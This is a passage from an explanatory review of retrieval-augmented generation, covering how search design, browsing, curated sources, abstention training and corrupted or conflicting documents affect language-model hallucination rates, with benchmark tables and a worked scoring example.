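Plain text needs the least preparation, since the documents usually exist already, and it keeps the reasons and exceptions that a table leaves out. Lewis and colleagues point out that people can read such a store and correct it by editing a document. But a text search returns only the best few matches and doesn't show whether there are more. A search for presidents of Peru who served for less than a year may find passages about two of them and miss the others. A database with the dates of each term returns the full list if the table is complete and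 the query is right. A database also suits totals, current prices and anything else that depends on exact values.

A knowledge graph suits questions that take several steps to answer, such as where the predecessor of Peru's president was born. The software follows one link to the predecessor and a second to the birthplace, even if no document mentions both. But someone has to extract the links and keep them up to date, and if one is missing, the software can't reach the answer. According to Shuster and colleagues, by 2021 neural systems that searched plain text had overtaken earlier question-answering methods that used graph structure, such as the hyperlinks between Wikipedia pages. That result favours text for general questions, but it doesn't show that text is better for collections where most of the information is in the links.

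Some database and graph errors are also harder to notice than a badly chosen passage. A reader who opens the passage can often see that it is off topic, but a query on the wrong column returns an exact but wrong number.

### One search or several

In the simplest setup, the software searches once and the model answers from the results. This is fast, uses little compute, and is easy to audit because there is only one query and one list of results. It works when the words of the question lead to the evidence. It tends to fail on the birthplace question because the useful search term is the predecessor's name, which has to come from an earlier search.

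An agent can search repeatedly, reading the first results, writing a new query and opening promising documents until it judges the evidence sufficient. Web search in current chat assistants usually works this way. Shuster and colleagues built an early form, in which the model drafted a reply, searched again with the draft and then wrote a second version. A wrong draft can send the next search in the wrong direction. Each round also takes time and adds text, and long inputs can lower performance even when they contain the right passage.

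*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a searching agent to check automatically whether a cited source supports a claim. The agent runs up to five searches, stops early if it has enough evidence, and opens full pages and PDF files. An older checker called SAFE always runs five searches and reads only the short snippets that the search engine displays. The agent agreed with human judges on 87.9% of the support decisions, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The gap could be due to chance, since the comparison covered little more than 120 claims. If it is real, opening the full documents may explain more of it than choosing when to stop.

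Retrieving more text can improve accuracy but also increase hallucination. Lewis and colleagues found that RAG-Sequence's accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising as they retrieved more passages, while RAG-Token's peaked at ten. Shuster and colleagues found that systems hallucinated more when given 25 passages than when given five.

### An early result from conversation

Shuster and colleagues provided the first widely known evidence that retrieval reduces hallucination in chatbots. They used conversations in which one person had access to Wikipedia, and tested the systems on topics that didn't occur in the training conversations. Researchers from their own laboratory checked 100 replies per system for any factual error. BART-Large, a language model with 400 million parameters, hallucinated in 68.2% of its replies without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the design and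 the number of passages retrieved.

In one conversation about Elvis Presley, the model without retrieval named "Love Me Do" as its favourite of his records and dated it to 1999, although it is a Beatles song from 1962. A version with retrieval named "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956.

A fall of this size can't be chance, even with only 100 replies per system. The comparisons between designs are less certain. For the best system, which combined all its passages before writing, the rate rose from 7.9% with five passages to 19.8% with 25. If each figure is based on 100 independent replies, the 95% interval for that rise is about 2 to 21 percentage points. RAG-Token's rise from 17.0% to 21.5% could easily be chance. The starting rate of 68.2% came from a model that is tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence of how much a newer model would gain.

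### The same models with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, comes close to a matched comparison for newer systems. OpenAI ran five models on three sets of open-ended prompts with web browsing on and off. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. The two LongFact sets ask for detailed answers about broad concepts and about specific objects, such as places. OpenAI's model o3 split each answer into factual claims and checked them on the web. The table gives the percentage of claims that were false, from OpenAI's results without browsing and OpenAI's results with it:

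| Model | Concepts, off → on | Objects, off → on | Biographies, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Browsing removed about three quarters or more of the false claims in biographies for every model. On broad concepts it removed few or none, and o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing. Changing the model mattered as much as browsing. In biographies, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had a lower error rate (3.7%) than o3 with browsing (5.7%).

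The rates are per claim, so a long answer can contain an error even when its rate is low. The grader was one of the tested models, and its mistakes could matter a great deal when the rates are near 1%. Biographies of notable people are also easy to look up. In real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's were false, and that 4.8% and 22.0% of their responses, respectively, contained at least one major error. When OpenAI checked its automatic grader for that test against people, they agreed on 75% of claims. The test had no matching run without browsing.

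Later cards are less useful for this question. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law and current events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) test hallucination by comparing each new model with an older one on deliberately difficult prompts, such as conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on those prompts, but a comparison between models can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of better training.

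### A harder test with citations

Fan and colleagues compared the same models with and without web search on much harder material. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the measure is the share of responses that use a software package or function that doesn't exist. The two models with both settings were OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5:

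| Hallucination rate, % | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search roughly halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The two small increases, in law for GPT-5.2-thinking and in programming for Claude Opus 4.5, could be due to chance because each cell has at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so they are best read as no measurable benefit.

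These rates are far above the less than 1% that OpenAI reports for a version of the same model, at least partly because the methods differ. Fan and colleagues chose obscure material, and they count a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't support it. OpenAI used typical ChatGPT prompts and looked only for factual errors. The citation rule also puts the model without search at a disadvantage, because it has to cite references from memory. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from being able to look up references rather than from getting more facts right.

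On the research questions, Fan and colleagues found that with search, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share whose content the source didn't support fell proportionally less, from 73.8% to 51.6% and from 83.9% to 29.5%, respectively. One reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so a model could find the right paper and still have to guess at its details. Claude Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages more often and GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, which probably accounts for some of the difference between them.

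### Cancer information and legal research

Specialist systems can search a collection that experts have checked. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots for Cancer Information*, compared three kinds of chatbot on questions about cancer. One searched material from a Japanese cancer information service, one used Google results, and one had no sources. With GPT-4 as the language model, the hallucination rates were 0% with the curated material, 6% with Google and about 40% without sources. With the older GPT-3.5, the rates were 6% with the curated material and 10% with Google.

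On questions the curated collection didn't cover, the chatbots that used Google hallucinated in 19% of cases with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5. A system with a curated source can thus have a very low error rate partly because it declines the questions its source doesn't cover, which are also the ones where a system using web search errs most often.

Law has large professional databases, and some vendors had advertised their research tools as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study run in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, against 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database. The study shows that many errors remain even with a professional database, but not how much the database reduced them, because the tools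 may also have differed from GPT-4 in their language model and instructions.

Their typology scores each response on two scales. A response can be correct, incorrect or a refusal, and its citations can support it, fail to support it or be missing. They count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. A correct response without a citation is only incomplete. They also traced the errors to four causes:

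- The search fetched the wrong cases, often because legal relevance doesn't follow from similar wording.
- The tool relied on an authority that did not apply. One answer described the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it.
- The tool accepted a false premise. When a question asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, one tool supplied reasons, though she had joined the majority.
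- The model misread the right material or reasoned badly from it.

The first two causes are mainly search problems, which a better language model would not necessarily fix. Vendors have updated their tools since 2024, so the error rates are out of date. The closest recent figures come from Fan and colleagues, who took 200 of their 250 legal questions from Magesh and colleagues' set. As the table shows, web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions but did not help GPT-5.2-thinking. Both are general-purpose models searching the open web, and a tool with a professional database might do better.

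### Why rare and recent facts benefit most

Retrieval can only remove errors that the model would otherwise make. Suppose a system with retrieval is right 95% of the time. If the model alone is right on 55% of the questions, retrieval raises accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the model alone is right on 97%, retrieval lowers accuracy by 2 points, because it occasionally fetches a misleading passage or the model misreads a good one. Well-known facts are also easier to find, so the loss is usually smaller than this, but the gain can't exceed the 3% of questions that the model alone got wrong.

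SimpleQA resembles the first case, since its short questions were chosen to be hard to answer from memory. The GPT-5 card reports 55% accuracy for gpt-5-thinking without the web, while Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% with web search. Broad concepts in OpenAI's browsing tests resemble the second case. Many pages explain them, the training text covers them well, and most of the models were already wrong on only about 1% of claims.

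Models also tend to guess about obscure facts. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known works, such as paintings from local galleries and rarely cited papers, and about works they had made up. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works but answer incorrectly about the real, obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text mentions an obscure work often enough for a model to recognize it but too rarely for the model to learn the details, which a retrieved page can supply.

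To measure the effect of familiarity, Shuster and colleagues counted how many words a reply shared with the passage that a human speaker had used at the same point in the conversation. Their best retrieval system scored 70% higher than the model without retrieval on topics from the training conversations and 85% higher on new topics. Word overlap is a crude measure of knowledge, but retrieval also helped more with invented names than with real ones in the matched pairs that Gu and colleagues used.

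Retrieval matters most for recent facts, because a model's weights contain nothing about events after its training text ends. But someone has to keep the index up to date. One of Shuster's systems described Thierry Henry as the current manager of Monaco, which was true when its copy of Wikipedia was made but not when the study appeared.

Retrieval also narrows the differences between models. Without browsing, o4-mini made far more errors in biographies than o3, but with browsing the two were nearly level. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports a similar pattern on Google's FACTS benchmark: closed-book accuracy was 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 55.8% for GPT-5 and 30.6% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and with web search it was 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The two parts of the benchmark are separate tests, so the differences between their scores don't measure the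 effect of search. Still, the gap between the highest and lowest of these models was 46 points closed-book and 11 with search, which suggests that a developer with a good search system can rely less on what the model has memorised.

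## Deciding whether to answer when the evidence is incomplete

A search nearly always returns passages, even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. These passages are often on the right topic but lack the needed fact, and the model has to decide whether to answer anyway. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with questions about the video game Minecraft. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the game's wiki first described the item after the collection's cut-off date, so the search found only pages listing leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points.

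On-topic text can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer when it would otherwise have abstained, because the text supplies material for an answer. A model given no passages may abstain. With the pages on horse armour, it has several numbers of the right kind and a list that looks complete. Training can make this worse. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* that a model fine-tuned only on passages that contain the answer never learns what to do when the answer is missing. In their illustration, a notice confirms a change of room without naming the new room, and the model repeats the old one.

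Thakur and colleagues opened each question with a short scene about a player, which drew the search towards familiar pages. When they removed the scene, all ten models they tested abstained more often on unanswerable questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) sorted the passages that models had retrieved for unanswerable questions. Six models abstained on only 16% to 20% of questions when all the passages seemed to support an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all the passages indicated that there was no answer. The questions differed between the two groups, which may explain part of the gap. Adding ten documents per question that indicated there was no answer raised abstention only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search rarely ranked them highly.

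### What counts as sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separate errors that come from missing evidence from errors in using it. They define a text as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for determining which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

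The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a developer can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, a false document can provide sufficient context.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label thousands of cases, giving it the definition and one worked example. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases (95% Wilson interval 87% to 96%). Checking only whether the known right answer appeared in the text matched the human labels in 81%.

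They then applied this automatic rater to three question sets. FreshQA has questions about changing facts, with web pages chosen by hand, and 77% of its cases had sufficient context. HotpotQA and Musique have questions that often require several linked facts, and only about 44% and 45% of their cases did. The table gives the percentage of right answers with sufficient and insufficient context:

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient / insufficient | Musique, sufficient / insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient / insufficient |
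|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Better retrieval would therefore help, but many errors would remain. The 115 hand-labelled cases show how the models failed, again in per cent:

| Model | Sufficient context: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: right / abstained / wrong |
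|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |

Gemini and Claude had similar accuracy, both on questions with sufficient context and on questions without it, but Claude gave far fewer wrong answers when the context was sufficient. When it was insufficient, both models answered wrongly more than a third of the time.

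### Whether retrieval makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues report that when they added retrieval, abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The size of Claude's fall is doubtful. By their accuracy figures, Claude answered just over half of HotpotQA correctly and more of the other two sets, so it can't have abstained on 52% of any of them. Retrieval can also turn abstentions into correct answers, so a fall in abstention isn't bad in itself. Newer studies use questions that have no answer, which give a clearer test.

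Xie and colleagues tested nine models, including o4-mini and Kimi K2, on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, such as one asking who won the 2030 World Cup. Search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the reported average for abstention on the other half fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by an average of 2.5 points.

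Thakur and colleagues found the opposite for a single search. They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. On 300 questions about later additions to Minecraft, one round of retrieval significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, invented a value of 8 for copper horse armour without retrieval but abstained with it. A model may be able to tell that copper horse armour is missing when the retrieved pages describe every other kind of armour.

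However, when the models could request up to two more rounds, correct abstention fell again in 30 configurations, and average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered abstention. Xie and colleagues allowed up to ten searches per question. As the limit rose, o4-mini abstained less, although its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches. The 2024 result therefore doesn't hold for retrieval in general, but both newer studies suggest that repeated searching makes models less likely to abstain.

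Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests more recent models on multiple-choice questions instead of retrieved text. When a wrong option replaced the right one, abstention rose by only 10.8 percentage points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.1 for ChatGPT Astra, the largest increases among eight models. Astra had already abstained on 63% of the questions when the right option was present, so a high abstention rate can mostly reflect general caution. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with retrieved text. Claude Sonnet 4 scored well on questions with insufficient evidence, but models also abstained on some questions that the evidence answered.

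### The cost of refusing whenever context is insufficient

A system that refused every question whose context the automatic rater found insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such cases correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the model took one step of the answer from the text and filled in the rest from memory. The rater had also mislabelled some cases.

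For GPT-4o on Musique, the reported figures imply about 71 right answers per 100 questions, 34 of them given with insufficient context. Refusing every question with insufficient context would lose almost half of the right answers and avoid at most 21 wrong ones. But on the hand-labelled cases, the same policy would lose few right answers, because Gemini and Claude were right in under 10% of the cases with insufficient context.

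### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues instead use the sufficiency label as one of two signals. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability that its answer is right. For open models, which are cheaper to query, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct.
2. A rater labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. They used a cheaper one here, with 88% accuracy on the hand-labelled cases. It reads long texts in chunks and accepts the whole text if any one chunk is sufficient, so it can miss evidence that is spread over two chunks.
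3. On questions with known answers, they fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns the two signals into a probability of error.
4. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system abstains when the probability of a right answer falls below it.
5. Varying the threshold produces a curve of accuracy against coverage. Coverage here means the share of questions the system answers, and accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

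Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence matched or beat using confidence alone at most levels of coverage. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the high-accuracy end of the curve and 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage. Gemma showed no gain on Musique because the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

Suppose that a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs 5 and an abstention scores 0. Under the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, answering then pays only if p, the probability of being right, exceeds 5/6, or 83.3%. Let c be the model's confidence, and let s be 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. An invented regression gives

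p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(−1.8 + 4c + 1.1s)).

Applied to 1,000 invented questions, and assuming that its probabilities are accurate, it gives:

| Confidence and context | Questions | p | Right / wrong if answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, sufficient | 400 | 95% | 380 / 20 | +280 |
| 0.9, insufficient | 200 | 86% | 172 / 28 | +32 |
| 0.5, sufficient | 200 | 79% | 158 / 42 | −52 |
| 0.5, insufficient | 200 | 55% | 110 / 90 | −340 |

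Lowering the threshold adds one row at a time, which traces the curve:

| Rows answered | Coverage | Accuracy | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 95.0% | 280 |
| First two | 60% | 92.0% | 312 |
| First three | 80% | 88.8% | 260 |
| All | 100% | 82.0% | −80 |

The best policy answers the questions in the first two rows. Refusing whenever context is insufficient would also answer 60% of the questions, but would score only 228, because it answers the third row instead of the second. The developer has to look at the accuracy of the answers that a lower threshold adds, because answering the third row loses points even though overall accuracy across the three rows is still above 83.3%.

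The result is sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the model were right on 82% of the questions in the second row instead of 86%, answering them would lose 16 points instead of gaining 32. A developer should therefore check the regression on questions that were not used to fit it, and refit it when the users' questions or the document collection change.

### Training models to answer, search again or abstain

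The easiest way to change the model's own behaviour is to instruct it. When Xie and colleagues told six models to consider abstaining, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4%, with accuracy at 69.6%.

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain less and answer wrongly more often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 3 7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. On Musique, the model then abstained on 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

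Li and colleagues had more success with matched examples. For each question, they trained the model to answer from the supporting passages, to give the same answer when misleading passages were added, and to abstain when only the misleading passages remained. On questions without support, Qwen3-8B went from always answering to never answering. Its accuracy on supported questions fell by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7. But when the text contained only one of several necessary documents, the model still answered 83% of the time. It had learned to recognise a failed search, but could seldom tell when evidence was incomplete. The scoring also counts a correct answer from memory as a failure, which suits only systems that must not use memory.

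*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to abstain only when neither its memory nor the retrieved text contains the answer. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered more of the answerable questions correctly than with an earlier method that also separates memory from retrieved text (53.7% against 49.0%), and it abstained on more of the unanswerable ones (75.9% against 59.6%). For Qwen3-8B, correct answers rose from 43.6% to 62.2%, but abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 47.6% to 40.8%.

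Agents that search repeatedly often learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards that, like most tests, favour guessing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the supporting evidence for a set of questions and found that such training cut a model's abstention on them from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Rewarding the agent for abstaining can make it abstain too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, against 1 for a right answer, and an agent trained from scratch declined 99.9% of questions, because declining is much easier to learn than searching.

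Their solution is to scale the reward to how often the model could already answer each question, so that declining an easy one earns little. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, reward "I don't know" only when none of the model's sampled attempts at a question succeeds, and mostly withhold this reward early in training. The table compares both methods with similar training that did not reward abstention:

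| Method and model size | Right, % of all questions | Right, % of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 45.1 → 44.8 | 45.1 → 52.9 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, 7 billion | 51.7 → 50.5 | 51.7 → 57.8 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues, 14 billion | 56.6 → 54.0 | 56.6 → 65.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7 billion | 55.2 → 52.9 | 55.9 → 66.2 |

Per 1,000 questions, the agent trained by Zhang and colleagues gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. That is an improvement under almost any penalty for wrong answers, but it doesn't make the agent safe to use where errors are serious. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses five, the agent's total improves from about −1,630 to −870, while a system that declined every question would score 0. The agent would therefore still need a threshold for deciding when to answer. The gain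 may also depend on the test conditions. When Yang and colleagues ran the released model in their own set-up with its original prompt, it never abstained on the questions with deleted evidence.

Yang and colleagues also train the agent to search again. It first learns from demonstrations that follow a chain of linked articles past misleading early results. During reinforcement learning, it then loses λ points for a wrong answer and earns a bonus for finding the necessary articles, whatever it answers. With λ set to 0.1, once the agent has found the supporting passage, answering raises its expected score even if the chance of being right is only just above 9%. In a collection with eight copies of a false claim, the trained 7-billion-parameter agent found the genuine source in 25.8% of runs, compared with 15.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 7.1% before any reinforcement learning.

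The agent was worse at judging when to abstain. It declined 37.6% of questions whose evidence was missing, but also 27.8% of those whose evidence was available. This gap of about 10 points is at the top of the 5-to-10-point range that Yang and colleagues found for the models they tested before applying their method. The same training on Llama 3.1 8B produced a much wider gap, 52.5% against 25.0%, though in a single training run.

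## Handling evidence that is false, contested or misreported

An answer can be false even when the search finds a passage that answers the question, and the error can arise in three ways. The source may be wrong, like a page that lists an outdated drug dose. The source may contradict the model's parametric memory, and the model has to choose between them without a way to tell which is right. Or the source may be right and the model may misstate it. A false source often conflicts with the model's memory, but if the fact is obscure, the model has no memory that contradicts it. When a fact has changed since training, the source is right and the model's memory is out of date.

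### From swapped names to graded errors

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found an easy way to create large numbers of conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. They took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, each with a passage containing the answer. Software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage, usually with another answer of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. A model asked whom the United States fought in the First World War answers "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and "Germany" if it relies on memory.

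They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers).

A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0. The study tested versions of T5, an early language model, that were trained to answer from a single passage. On questions similar to the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It also rose when a worse search supplied the training passages, presumably because a model that often receives useless passages learns to ignore them.

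The remedy was to add altered passages to the training data, with the substituted answer marked as correct. This cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy from 21.4% to 25.8% on unaltered questions from a news collection that the model had not trained on.

By 2024, the larger problem was that models followed false documents. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They varied the size of the error in the documents by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with slight, significant or comical variants. In one example, the reference page gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It answered 30 mg when given the correct page and 45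 mg when given a page altered to that figure. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to its wrong answer of 20 mg.

Models were generally less likely to adopt a false value when it was further from the truth or when they were confident in their own answer. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false value in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When only the document was right, each model kept its own wrong answer in about 4% of cases.

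The difference from the 2021 results may come partly from the documents as well as the models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies and attributes their disagreement to the quality of the evidence. Models answered from memory in 47% of cases when a passage had only a swapped name, but followed the passage in 96% when it was a fluent argument for the false answer. A swapped name can leave clues that the passage was altered, such as Taiwan being the enemy in a European war. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the wording of the question also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) finds that passages change models' answers least on facts that people dispute or that change over time, even though changed facts are a main reason to use retrieval.

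### Corrupted documents and newer models

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, published in October 2026, tested newer models on a damaged knowledge base. (The similarly named *RAG-Stress*, by Zhou and colleagues, is a separate study.) They turned 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles that name the right option. A language model then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

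- **Factual corruption:** the article names a wrong option as correct.
- **Contradiction:** the right option stays, but an added statement asserts a different one.
- **Numeric typo:** a number has a missing, extra or transposed digit, but the label of the right option stays.
- **Irrelevant text:** the article gains two or three off-topic sentences.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on 700 questions, averaged over the three levels of severity:

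| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean articles | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
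| All versions mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The five models were almost equal with clean articles, so testing only with those would have hidden their differences. When the articles named a wrong option, every model did worse than without retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 3.9 points and Qwen3 32B by 53.2. Qwen had answered more questions correctly from memory, so knowing the subject didn't protect a model from a false article about it.

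Severity mattered much less than the kind of damage. An obviously inferior option misled the models about as often as a tempting one, with differences of at most four points. ClashEval had found that larger errors were easier to resist, but the wrong options in an exam question are probably all fairly plausible. Moderate contradictions harmed four of the five models more than subtle or obvious ones did. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 41.1% of questions correctly with moderate contradictions, compared with 55.7% with subtle ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. No human checked the severity labels, so this pattern may reflect how the language model wrote the statements.

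The good results for typos and irrelevant text are only partly reassuring, because those articles still named the right option. In a real collection, a typo can be a factual error, such as a wrong digit in a dose. The mixed condition is closer to a neglected knowledge base, because about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged but the models could compare them with clean ones. In that condition, three models still did better with retrieval than from memory, and the other two did slightly worse.

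Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Its score without retrieval is oddly low, below that of the older Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring counted the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, which may have misread some replies.

### Whether the model reports the conflict

If a model warns users that a document contradicts other evidence, they can check the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give this warning. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics. Without documents, each model had answered every question correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a plausible document supporting a wrong answer.

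On these and one older set of multiple-choice questions, the models usually chose the document's answer. They did so less often on FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. Only about a third of all responses mentioned the conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often and drew the fewest warnings, so a reader can't rely on a warning when a falsehood is convincing.

Luo and colleagues separate silent adoption, in which the model follows the document without comment, from flagged adoption, in which it points out the conflict and follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, mentions of the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the answer. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so their users would not see those warnings.

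The models also differed on realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a document containing a false claim. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often when the stakes were high. Either response is safer than a leaflet that repeats the error, but a refusal helps the user only if the model explains what is wrong with the document.

### The dilemma in training

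Developers can train a model to follow the passages it is given or to resist them. A model that always follows them repeats their false claims, while one that resists them ignores corrections to its own outdated or mistaken memory. Which mistake does more harm depends on how often the passages are wrong.

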